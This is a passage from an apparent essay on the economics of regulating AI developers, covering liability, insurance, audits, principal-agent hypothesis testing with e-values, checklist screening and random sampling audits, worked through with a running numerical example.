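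*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but Trout thought it would bankrupt many AI startups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both companies have become far more valuable since then, so they could probably survive a larger claim today, but not an unlimited one.

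Firms seem to take less care when bankruptcy protects them. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents, including Judson Boomhower's work on oil drilling, which also suggests that compulsory insurance can help. But he concludes, to his surprise, that bankruptcy protection is not the main problem at frontier AI companies. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because they believe they are in a race with enormous stakes.

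In the running example, suppose such a race raises the value of release to an unsafe developer from 100 to 1,000, mostly because release would take customers from rivals. Society gains little from that shift, but the developer would now release even if it had to pay for the full expected harm of 200. Deterring it would take a bond of 5,000, five times the harm from an accident.

### Harms that nobody can trace

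A developer also escapes payment if nobody can prove that its system caused the harm. For example, someone defrauded by an AI agent may never learn which company's model the agent used. If victims can trace only half of all accidents, a bond of 500 costs an unsafe developer an expected 50, and the regulator needs a bond of 1,000 to keep that developer out. If victims can trace only one in ten, the regulator needs a bond of 5,000. A safe developer expects to lose 10 under either of these larger bonds, so larger penalties can make up for poor tracing as long as developers can pay them.

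Untraced accidents weaken liability more if they are more common among unsafe developers, perhaps because careless companies keep poor records. Suppose victims can trace 80% of the accidents that safe developers cause, but only 20% of those that unsafe ones cause. The chance of having to pay is then 1.6% for a safe developer and 4% for an unsafe one. The unsafe developer's expected penalty is only two and a half times as large, the same ratio as for the required work. A regulator that relies on liability therefore has good reason to make developers keep logs.

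Courts could also make negligence easier to prove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that they adopt a malfunction doctrine for negligence cases involving AI models. A similar doctrine for defective products already lets courts infer a defect from the way a product failed. The AI version would help victims who can't identify the developer's mistake, but only if they know which model harmed them.

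Developers can't always volunteer for larger penalties. Courts generally don't enforce contracts that set damages above the expected harm, and Daughety and Reinganum point out in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* that a firm would typically have to promise more than the expected harm to prove its product safe. If a developer offered customers five times their losses, they might not believe the offer, because no court would enforce it. A legislature could still set larger penalties by law.

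### Catastrophes after which nobody can collect

Liability can only screen developers by the accidents they expect to pay for. Suppose that safe and unsafe developers both have a 2% chance of causing an ordinary accident, but the unsafe developer also has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe so large that nobody could collect the penalty afterwards. Both developers then expect to lose 10 on a bond of 500, and no penalty, however large, would separate them.

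Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and notes that a risk to human existence would leave governments unable to pay too. To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind associated with uninsurable risks, the court should add punitive damages to cover those risks. In the example, this would work only if unsafe developers also had more of the smaller accidents. If their chance of one were 4%, compared with 2% for safe developers, a penalty of 2,500 would keep them out, while a safe developer would expect to pay 50.

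That penalty is two and a half times the harm. LawAI says courts have been reluctant to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of a victim's losses, but it still thinks the proposal fits the purpose of such damages. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely small accidents are related to large ones. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research.

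Chen and Hua find a similar limit in an economic model of AI that can harm third parties. Making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society. But when developers can aim research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule achieves the best outcome, and regulation that directly limits those risks can do better.

### How insurance can undo the screening

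Safe developers that can't post a bond of 500 themselves could buy insurance instead, but an insurer that can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones has to charge them all the same premium. Cover of 500 costs the insurer 10 in expected claims for a safe developer and 100 for an unsafe one, so if half are safe, it breaks even at a premium of 55. Both types keep 45 after paying the premium, so both release. Society loses an average of 10 per developer, the same as if the regulator had approved everyone without a bond.

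This can happen only if safe developers have no better option. If they could post their own bonds, they would expect to lose 10 instead of paying 55, so they would leave the insurer. The insurer would then have only unsafe customers and would have to charge 100, which would drive them out too. This is the same process that destroys the used-car market in Akerlof's model, but here it would help the regulator. Pooled insurance therefore does the most damage when safe developers lack the capital to post bonds, or when the law requires everyone to buy insurance.

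An insurer can preserve some of the screening by leaving part of the risk with the developer. Suppose the developer bears the first 300 of the penalty and the insurer covers the other 200. If the insurer can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones, it charges both 22. An unsafe developer's total expected cost is then 82 and a safe one's is 28, a difference of 54. A bond of 300 without insurance would produce the same difference.

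In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) proves this more generally for professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and translation agencies. Clients can't tell from a fluent report whether anyone at the firm can still catch the AI's mistakes. A firm can show that it has kept this ability by pledging to pay for errors, since a competent firm expects to pay less often. Its insurer covers part of the pledged payment and may audit the firm. If the audit reveals whether the firm is competent, the insurer sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it charges a standard premium.

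Applied to developers, and leaving out the insurer's markup, Bauer's result is

difference in expected cost = D·(p_U − p_S)·[r + (1 − r)·q].

Here D is the size of the pledge or bond, p_U and p_S are the accident probabilities of the unsafe and safe developers, r is the share the developer bears itself, and q is the probability the audit reveals its type. If r and q are both zero, the two types pay the same and no pledge can separate them. If either is positive, the single-crossing condition holds, because a larger pledge always adds more to the unsafe developer's cost than to the safe developer's. With D at 500 and r at 60%, the formula gives the following results.

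| Chance that the audit reveals the type | Cost to an unsafe developer | Cost to a safe developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 28 | 54 |
| 50% | 91 | 19 | 72 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Only a perfect audit keeps the unsafe developer out without additional burden. If the audit succeeds half the time, the unsafe developer still keeps 9, so the regulator has to add 3.6 units of burden.

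Insurers' money therefore improves screening only when insurers investigate their customers. In Bauer's model, separating power is at most W + (1 + λ)·q·K, where W is the firm's own capital, λ is the insurer's markup, q is the quality of its audits (from 0 for none to 1 for perfect) and K is the amount it can pay. Without audits, this limit equals W, however large K is. In an example with W at 1.2, K at 1.8 and a markup of 25%, the limit rises from 1.2 without audits to 3.45 with perfect audits. An insurer that doesn't audit and charges every firm the same rate also makes competent firms subsidise the others. In the same example, competent firms keep 49% of the benefit of certification, compared with 97% when audits are perfect.

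Bauer's insurer can look at training logs, emergency drills and staff rosters, which are good evidence of whether people are staying in practice. An AI developer's insurer could similarly inspect security and testing procedures, but it would find it far harder to establish that a model has no hidden misalignment. For such claims, insurers can meet the monitoring condition only if they have much of the knowledge that the regulator lacks.

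### Would insurers monitor frontier developers?

Insurance weakens a company's reason to take care, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though it did not fund his research.

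He expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Customers already punish a developer whose product often fails them, so insurers can add little there. But he thinks developers neglect rare disasters, because they are racing for market share and because rivals would share the benefits of their safety research. He also suspects a version of the winner's curse, in which the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risks. In the running example, this company would be an unsafe developer that believes it is safe. It would gladly post a bond, but an insurer might see the risk more clearly and charge it more.

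Insurers try harder to prevent harm when one claim could ruin them, because they can't wait years for accident data before acting. They also do better at it when liability is clear and strict. When customers can dispute fault in court, an insurer may find it cheaper to help them avoid blame than to prevent harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

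Trout's best evidence that monitoring can both separate safer customers from riskier ones and make customers safer comes from American car insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that safer drivers were more willing to let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount, and that these drivers became 30% safer once monitored. But car insurers learn from a vast number of journeys, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Trout concludes from insurers' experience with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism that insurers can usually price known dangers, even very uncertain ones, but struggle with dangers that nobody has thought of.

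The market will not provide much catastrophe cover by itself. New AI liability policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, according to Bauer, and since January 2026 some general liability policies have excluded generative AI. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He wants the law to require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then be insuring itself.

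Members of a mutual would have a strong reason to watch one another, because they would all pay for each member's accidents. But if the mutual charged every member the same, the premium would again be the pooled 55. It would have to charge each member according to its risk, even when the riskiest member was also one of its owners.

### A state insurer that surveys experts

For catastrophes too large for any private insurer, Trout's 2024 paper proposes a compulsory government programme. Developers that train models above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. The government would collect the fee before any disaster, so the programme wouldn't depend on anyone being able to pay for the damage afterwards. It could spend the money on safety research. American nuclear operators once paid similar fees, but these depended only on a plant's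 maximum power output, so operators had no reason to run the plant more carefully to lower them.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward them through a Bayesian truth serum. Drazen Prelec proposed this method in 2004 for questions whose true answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn more. In its basic form,

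score of an answer = log(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose experts predict on average that 20% of them will say a certain disaster is likely, but 30% do. Answering "likely" then scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, while answering "unlikely" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13. The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who thinks the disaster is likely will expect that answer to be more common than others predict, and so expect to score higher by giving it.

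Respondents do best by telling the truth only if they expect most others to do so and have nothing else at stake. Developers have something at stake because a lower risk estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests paying much more for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Respondents could still collude, so he proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. He says the few existing studies support the method but acknowledges that it needs more testing.

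These safeguards also remove some of the information that the survey is meant to collect. A developer knows more about its own system than anyone else, but the government would ignore its estimate or outnumber it with those of people who know less. The survey therefore can't reveal a fault that only the developer has seen. If the experts in the running example couldn't distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, they would estimate every developer's harm at the average, 110. A fee of 110 is more than any developer earns, so nobody would release a system and society would get nothing, just as if the regulator had refused everyone.

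### Can a low price show that a product is safe?

Liability also affects what customers can learn from a product's price. Daughety and Reinganum study a firm that knows how safe its product is and sells it to customers who don't. A safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer payments for accidents. Its total cost per unit is higher than a less safe product's if the firm pays for few accidents, and lower if the firm pays for most of them.

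In an invented example, a safe unit costs 49 to make and an unsafe one 40. Their chances of causing an accident are again 2% and 20% respectively, but each accident costs 200. Customers would buy 200 − p units at a price of p if they faced no risk, and one unit fewer for every 1 of expected loss they would bear themselves. The formulas in Daughety and Reinganum's 2008 paper give the following results.

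| | Customers bear the whole loss | Firm bears three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the safe product if customers could see its safety | 122.5 | 125.5 |
| Price that proves it is safe | 167.8 | 110.8 |
| Safe units sold at that price | 28 | 88 |
| Profit on the safe product | 3,347 | 5,187 |
| Profit on the unsafe product | 3,600 | 3,600 |

When customers bear the loss, the safe firm shows it is safe by charging a high price. This reduces sales, and an unsafe firm would lose more profit on each lost sale because its units are cheaper to make. When the firm bears most of the loss, the safe firm instead charges a low price. This increases sales, and an unsafe firm would pay more in claims on each extra unit. In both cases, the unsafe firm would earn 3,600 by copying the safe firm's price, no more than it earns by admitting it is unsafe.

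In this example, liability makes it much cheaper for the safe firm to prove its safety. The firm would earn about 5,402 if customers could see how safe its product was. Having to signal safety lowers that by 2,056 when customers bear the loss, but by only 215 when the firm bears three quarters of it. Without liability, the safe firm earns less than the unsafe one, so it has little reason to make its product safer.

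Daughety and Reinganum had already found the same pattern across a range of safety levels in *Product Safety* (1992). They also show that when liability is high, the least safe products force every safer firm to cut its price further to stand out. Before developing its product, a firm might therefore welcome a minimum safety standard.

These results assume that the victims are the firm's own customers, who therefore care about safety when they buy, and that the firm can't go bankrupt. Both assumptions often fail for AI. Customers would have less reason to pay for safety if most of the harm fell on strangers, and a nearly bankrupt developer would worry little about further claims. A low price is also hard to interpret when investors are subsidizing it to gain market share.

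### A choice between audits and liability

Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 article for the Wall Street Journal, proposes that regulators let developers choose between auditing and liability. A developer that gives a certified auditor full access gets lighter rules, while one that keeps its secrets pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault. An unsafe developer should fear the auditor and choose liability, which would reveal that it is unsafe.

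The running example doesn't need the audit track if developers can pay for the full harm of 1,000. An unsafe developer expects to pay 200 under liability, so it stays out. A safe developer expects to pay 20, so it will choose the audit only if the audit costs less. Society gains nothing from that choice, because the 20 would have gone to victims, while an audit uses up people's time.

If developers can pay only 300, liability no longer keeps the unsafe developer out. It chooses the liability track, expects to pay 60 and keeps 40. A safe developer expects to pay only 6 on the same track, so it will choose the audit only if that costs less than 6. If the safe developer does choose the audit, the regulator can tell that the one on the liability track is unsafe, but it has already promised to let that developer release. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make the liability track more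 expensive, and the unsafe developer might then choose the audit and hope to pass.

An imperfect audit can still deter unsafe developers. Suppose a developer that fails the audit pays a fine of 300 and can't release. If the audit catches one unsafe developer in four, an unsafe developer has a 75% chance of earning 100 and a 25% chance of losing 300, so its expected gain is zero. But if the audit also wrongly failed one safe developer in four, safe developers would expect to gain nothing either. The audit track works only if unsafe developers fail much more often than safe ones.

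For some claims, this is reasonable to expect. A developer can show a confidential auditor evidence that it would never publish, such as security weaknesses or failed tests. But the auditor has to know that it has seen everything, as Milgrom's buyers do, and even then it couldn't rule out a kind of misalignment that nobody knows how to detect. The audit track assumes that auditors can verify claims that a model has no such misalignment, which they can't. Auditors may also not want to report what they find.

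If auditors could reliably identify unsafe developers, a regulator could audit everyone instead of offering the menu. The menu would still be useful to safe developers with valuable secrets, who might prefer liability to an inspection.

Fryer himself says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose on merit better than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This is one economist's account of his own clients, but it is a reason to be careful with liability. The running example leaves out the risk that courts will punish developers that did nothing wrong. If they sometimes do, liability costs safe developers more than 20, and some of them will stay out too.

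## How can a test screen developers who know more than the tester?

A regulator can learn about an AI system from both its safety test result and the developer's decision to apply for the test. The decision is informative because a developer that expects its system to fail has little reason to pay for a test. Whether it still applies depends on its chance of passing, the value of a pass and the cost of the test.

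Suppose that a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and that a developer needs a pass before it can release. If the test is free, everyone applies, since even an unsafe developer has a 20% chance of earning 100. If applying costs 20, the unsafe developer no longer expects to gain anything, so it stays out. The safe developer expects to earn 95 and keeps 75 after paying. (This assumes that developers can't manipulate the result, which they often can.)

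The cost has to rise with the prize. If approval were worth 1,000, an unsafe developer would pay up to 200 for a 20% chance of it, so applying would have to cost 200. In general, let α be the false-pass rate, meaning the probability that an unsafe system passes, R the profit from approval and C the cost of applying. An unsafe developer stays out if

α·R ≤ C.

A safe developer that passes with probability π applies if π·R exceeds C. In the running example, any cost C of at least 20 but below 95 meets both conditions.

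The false-pass rate must therefore be no higher than C/R. A 5% rate, the usual standard in much of science, deters unsafe developers only if the profit from approval is at most 20 times the cost of applying. Any fixed rate is too lenient for products whose profit is large enough relative to that cost.

Society loses the 20 only if the test uses it up, not if the regulator collects it as a fee. The table shows the average gain to society per developer if the regulator approves every system that passes.

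| Share of safe developers | Free test | Test with a fee of 20 | Test that uses up 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10.4 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 28 | 38 | 28 |
| 90% | 66.4 | 68.4 | 50.4 |

Charging a fee for the test is better than testing for free in every row of the table. As with the permit, a purely wasteful burden is worth imposing only when safe developers are scarce enough, which here means fewer than half of all developers.

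A refundable deposit costs safe developers even less. Suppose each applicant puts down 25 and gets it back if its system passes. An unsafe developer then has a 20% chance of earning 100 and an 80% chance of losing 25, so its expected profit is zero. A safe developer expects to lose only 1.25 of its deposit.

### A licence that depends on the evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) builds a general contract on this rule. A regulator (the principal) deals with a company (the agent) that knows whether its product works. The company chooses a licence from a menu, then pays C to run a trial. Each licence sets a cap on the company's profit for every possible trial result. The regulator only has to make sure that no company with a worthless product can expect to recover C from any licence on the menu, a property that Bates and colleagues call incentive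 alignment. The regulator doesn't need to know how many companies have worthless products.

Their contract relies on an e-value, a statistical measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, here that a system is unsafe. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the payout from a bet of 1 against the hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the hypothesis is true. In the running example, an applicant stakes 20 and receives 100 if its system passes, so each 1 staked pays out 5 after a pass and 0 after a failure. The average payout is 1 for an unsafe system and 4.75 for a safe one. Bates and colleagues show that a licence is incentive-aligned exactly when dividing it by C gives an e-value.

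The value of a licence can also increase gradually with the strength of the evidence. Many trials report a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong if the product were worthless. If P is the p-value, a licence worth C/(2√P) is safe to offer, because its average value for a worthless product is exactly C. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) points out that if the licence were worth C/P instead, a company with a worthless product could expect an infinite profit. If the company pays C = 20, a p-value of 0.01 earns it a licence worth 100 under the safe formula, while a p-value of 0.25 earns it one worth 20, just enough to recover what it paid.

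The central theorem is about a regulator that doesn't know the mix of applicants and wants the best worst-case guarantee. A menu provides that guarantee if and only if it is incentive-aligned. No menu can guarantee society more than zero, because every company might have a worthless product. An incentive-aligned menu guarantees zero, because companies with worthless products stay out and the rest do no harm. Any other menu attracts some companies with worthless products, and if there are enough of them, the losses exceed the gains. The free test in the table, for example, becomes harmful once fewer than about 21% of developers are safe.

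Worst-case reasoning is cautious, and a regulator that knows more can sometimes do better. For example, a regulator that knew 90% of developers were safe would prefer the free test to one that used up 20, even though the free test lets some unsafe developers through.

The contract also helps when the regulator doesn't know how much each release would earn, whereas a fixed burden fails. Bates and colleagues show that if the menu contains every incentive-aligned licence, a company with a good product will choose an all-or-nothing one. This licence allows the company its full profit R if the evidence is strong enough and nothing otherwise, with a false-pass rate of exactly C/R. With C at 20, a developer that could earn 100 chooses a test with a false-pass rate of 20%, and one that could earn 1,000 chooses a rate of 2%. The larger developer accepts the stricter test because the menu contains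 no lenient licence that allows such a large profit. But the regulator has to enforce the profit caps, or the larger developer could take the licence for 100 and earn 1,000 anyway.

### Placebos and blockbuster drugs

Bates and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug trial that costs $10 million. An ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, about 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of approval to 0.5% would make the company expect a loss again.

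They then examine three simplified versions of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. The table gives how much a company could expect to make by putting a placebo through each version.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
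| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Requiring two successful trials is enough to deter companies from seeking approval for placebos, except with the most profitable drugs. The loosest standard is unusual, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Bates and colleagues also cite a similar 2016 analysis by Aleksey Tetenov, who concluded that even a 15% false-pass rate would deter applications for ineffective drugs in the average case. The two analyses differ mainly because Bates and colleagues look at unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

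These calculations leave out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers that refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug, all of which would discourage a bluff. They also assume that the company knows its drug is useless, which companies seldom do. Bates and colleagues reply that there is an almost endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, many of which would be worth another trial if the standard were loose enough.

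The same arithmetic is discouraging for AI. If a safety evaluation cost $10 million and a release was worth $10 billion, the false-pass rate would have to be 0.1% or lower. At a 5% rate, applying would have to cost $500 million. The regulator would also need to know the rate. Drug testers can estimate it because they know how a placebo behaves in a trial, but AI testers have no comparable supply of systems with the hidden faults they worry about. They can deliberately train a fault into a model, but that fault may be easier to catch than one that arose by accident.

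### Applicants who are unsure of their own safety

An entry cost of 20 keeps out a developer that is certain its system is unsafe. A developer that is only 90% certain has a 27.5% chance of passing, so it applies and expects a net gain of 7.5. The cost that works in the simplest version of the example therefore screens out very few developers with real doubts about their system's safety.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study applicants of this kind. Each knows only the probability q that its product is ineffective. By applying, it reveals that q is below some limit, since otherwise the test would not be worth the money. For a developer that cares only about its average profit, the limit is

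q ≤ (π − C/R)/(π − α).

A regulator can use the limit to work out how far to trust a pass. The following figures apply it to the running example.

| Cost of applying | Highest q at which a developer applies | Highest chance that an approved system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 60% | 24% |
| 80 | 20% | 5% |

A higher cost makes approval more trustworthy, but at 80 a developer that is certain of its safety expects to keep only 15.

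Shi and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for applicants with any degree of risk aversion, and show that in general nobody can improve on it. Risk aversion makes an application more informative. Suppose that a developer's satisfaction is the square root of its wealth, as for the insurance customers described earlier, and that applying costs 80. A small developer with wealth of 81 would lose nearly everything if its system failed, so it applies only if it puts q below about 9%. A developer with wealth of 10,000 applies if it puts q anywhere up to almost 20%. The regulator can therefore trust the small developer's application more, but it loses some good applicants, because a small developer that is 90% sure its system is safe stays out even though a rich one that is equally sure would apply.

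Like the permit scheme, this approach works less well if developers are overconfident about their own safety.

### A choice of tests

A regulator may learn more by letting developers choose between tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* analyses menus in which each option combines a pass threshold, a cost of applying and a reward for passing. Here is an invented menu with two options, one of which leads to a smaller release.

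| | Lenient test, full release | Strict test, smaller release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a safe system passes | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that an unsafe system passes | 20% | 5% |
| Value of approval | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of applying | 58 | 20 |
| Expected gain if 90% sure of being safe | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Expected gain if 50% sure of being safe | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Expected gain if certain of being unsafe | −38 | −17 |

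A developer that is confident its system is safe chooses the lenient test, and a doubtful one chooses the strict test. A regulator that knew how likely each system was to be safe would want the same choices. A developer that is certain its system is unsafe chooses neither test.

The paper's main result is that a well-designed menu can match the error rates of a regulator that knew every applicant's odds. The regulator doesn't need to know how common each kind of applicant is, and it can make the extra expense over offering a single test as small as it likes.

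But the regulator has to control the rewards as well as the tests. Suppose both tests in the invented menu led to a full release worth 100. Every developer would choose the lenient test, because it would raise everyone's chance of passing by the same 15 percentage points, and the regulator would learn nothing from their choices. The paper likewise finds that when rewards are fixed, the structure of the test limits which applicants a menu can separate. A regulator that can allow releases of different sizes therefore has an advantage over one that can only approve or refuse.

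### Evidence that arrives in stages

Developers usually test a model many times, and the evidence accumulates. An unsafe developer that can watch the results and stop when they happen to look good will pass an ordinary test more often than the test's stated false-pass rate implies.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) designs contracts that remain safe when the company can stop testing whenever it likes. The contracts replace the e-value with an e-process, a running score that is a valid e-value whenever the company stops, provided the company can't foresee future results. If the regulator pays only at the end, a contract deters every company with a worthless product if and only if the contract's rewards, divided by the entry cost, form an e-process.

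The regulator can also reward the company at milestones. The score starts at 1, and for a worthless product the chance that it ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. A reward of r at that level is therefore worth at most r/a on average to a company with such a product. The regulator can offer any set of milestones for which these amounts add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 20, it could allow a limited release worth 40 when the score reaches 4, and a full release worth another 60 when it reaches 6. Each milestone uses up 10 of the 20. If the regulator allowed only the full release, worth 100 in total, it could do so at a score of 5, so allowing a limited release earlier means requiring a somewhat higher score for the full one.

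In the milestone version, a company keeps what it has earned even if later results are bad, whereas a safety regulator would probably want to withdraw a limited release. Withdrawal wouldn't weaken deterrence, because it could only reduce an unsafe developer's expected gain, but it would make the scheme less attractive to safe developers. Companies in the model also pay only once, at entry. Bates and colleagues have a version in which they pay at every stage, but the regulator must fix the number of stages in advance.

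### Why a checklist can fail

AI rules often contain several requirements, and Singh and colleagues prove that this can make perfect screening impossible. Screening is perfect when every non-compliant provider stays out and every compliant one enters. A provider's evidence distribution describes how likely each test result is for that provider. Perfect screening is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, called a credal set. Closed means, roughly, that a provider exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. Convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

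A checklist can break the second condition. Suppose a provider passes only if fewer than 5% of its answers leak private data and fewer than 5% give dangerous advice, and suppose no answer does both.

| | Leaks private data | Gives dangerous advice | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0% | No |
| Model B | 0% | 8% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 4% | 4% | Yes |

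Suppose the entry fee is 20 and the licence depends on a single answer. The expected value of any licence for the mixture is the average of its expected values for A and B. If that value is below 20 for both A and B, it is also below 20 for the mixture. The regulator must therefore either attract a non-compliant model or keep out the mixture. If it keeps out the mixture, it also keeps out an honest provider whose only model has failure rates of 4% and 4%, because that model and the mixture produce the same evidence.

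This averaging argument proves half of the theorem. To prove the other half, Singh and colleagues use the fact that a flat boundary can separate a closed, convex set from any point outside it. Each compliant provider has such a boundary between it and the set, and the regulator can turn that boundary into a licence that is profitable only on the provider's side.

The remedy is to treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant. In the example, leaks and dangerous advice together must then stay below 5%. This rule excludes A and B, but it also excludes a provider with 3% of each, which met both original limits. If compliant providers were spread evenly over the combinations that the original limits permit, the remedy would exclude half of them. With three limits, it would exclude five in six.

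Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the checklist with a related measure without this problem, such as a weighted average. This is also a compromise, because if the regulator capped the two failures at a combined 10%, it would keep the honest provider but also admit A and B.

The paper describes the mixture as a way round the rules, because the provider has improved neither model. But in the example, the mixture's users do face only a 4% risk of each failure, as the rules required, so the mixture is a way round them only if the regulator cares about each model separately.

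A checklist can also work better than the single-answer example suggests if the regulator judges many answers together. Suppose it examines 1,000 independent answers and passes a provider with fewer than 50 failures of each kind. Models A and B almost never pass, while the honest provider passes about 87% of the time. The averaging argument no longer applies, because a provider that sends each request to A or B at random produces a different batch of answers from one that picks a single model for the whole test. Providers close to the limits are still hard to sort.

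The paper's experiments are small. In the first, the regulator bans three slightly uneven distributions over three outcomes, and a provider mixes them so that each outcome has a probability of exactly one third. A regulator that tests only against the three banned distributions licenses the provider, but one that also tests against their mixtures does not.

The second experiment uses pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appear against water, so an ordinary model learns to rely on the background. To keep such models out, the regulator charges a fee of 15 and caps licences at 250. A model trained to resist the shortcut reached the cap, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. This was a favourable test for the method because the regulator defined non-compliance using an ordinary model of the same kind, and a regulator would rarely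 have such a good example of a hidden safety fault.

The third experiment simulates a fairness rule under which the rates of positive predictions for two groups must differ by less than 60 percentage points. The licence kept out providers that broke the rule, but also some that obeyed it. Providers with a gap of 50 points stayed out, and only those with a gap of about 45 or less took part.

### Checking only some developers

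If a penalty is available, a regulator doesn't have to test everyone. Suppose it asks developers whether they are safe, checks a random share m of those that say yes, and refuses release to any that lied and fines them F. If the check is always right, lying earns an unsafe developer 100 when nobody checks and costs it F when somebody does. It tells the truth if

m ≥ 100/(100 + F).

| Fine for a false claim | Share of claims to check | Average gain to society if a check costs 10 |
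|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35 |
| 100 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 900 | 10% | 39.5 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 39.95 |

Large fines let the regulator check less often, but only if developers can pay them. The regulator must also keep checking even when it expects to find nothing, just as it must impose a burden it has announced.

A tester doesn't need to check a developer that admits to being unsafe, because a developer gains nothing by falsely claiming to be unsafe. Robert Townsend used the same logic in a 1979 paper on contracts in which one side must pay to verify what the other says. A lender that can't see a borrower's income should ask for a fixed repayment and investigate only borrowers who say they can't afford it. Townsend also showed that random checks can be better than checking every such claim.

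If checks are sometimes wrong, safe developers face a minimum expected loss. For example, the test from the start of this section misses 20% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the regulator uses it with a fine of 900, it must now check 12.5% of claims, and a safe developer expects to lose 6.25 through wrong findings. A larger fine lets the regulator check fewer developers but makes each mistake cost more, so the expected loss stays at 6.25 unless the check becomes more accurate.

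Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied in 2014 whom a regulator should check when it can't fine anyone. In their model, several applicants want the same prize, such as a government contract, and each knows how much society would gain by choosing it. The best rule names a favourite in advance and sets a threshold. If every rival's claimed value, minus the cost of checking that rival, is below the threshold, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise the regulator checks the applicant whose claimed value minus checking cost is highest, and that applicant wins if its claim was true. Other things equal, the favourite should be the applicant that is most expensive to check. This saves money, but applied to AI it would reward developers for being hard to inspect.

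A regulator can also check a random sample of a system's work. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that an auditor secretly choose some of a system's future requests and publish the choice in a sealed record that the auditor can't change later. The auditor opens the record and judges the sampled answers only after the system has given them. If the system can't tell which requests are in the sample, its failure rate on them should match its failure rate in ordinary use.

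The developer also has to declare what people use the system for, and might understate the riskiest uses. deVadoss would compare the declaration with real traffic and charge a penalty that grows with the square of the error. No finite penalty makes the declaration perfectly honest, because the penalty for a small enough lie is less than the gain. But quadrupling the penalty halves his limit on how many failures a developer can hide this way.

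The tester also needs to charge for repeated attempts. If one fee of 20 covered three tries at the test from the running example, an unsafe system would pass at least once 49% of the time, so the fee would have to rise to 49 to deter its developer. Charging for each try restores the deterrent, but mistakes still accumulate among developers that apply. deVadoss notes that rerunning the same test each time a system returns to the market gives no overall protection. With a 5% error rate, a system just bad enough to deserve refusal has a 51% chance of getting at least one wrong certificate in 14 attempts. Halving the permitted error rate with each attempt solves that problem, but eventually even good systems can't pass.

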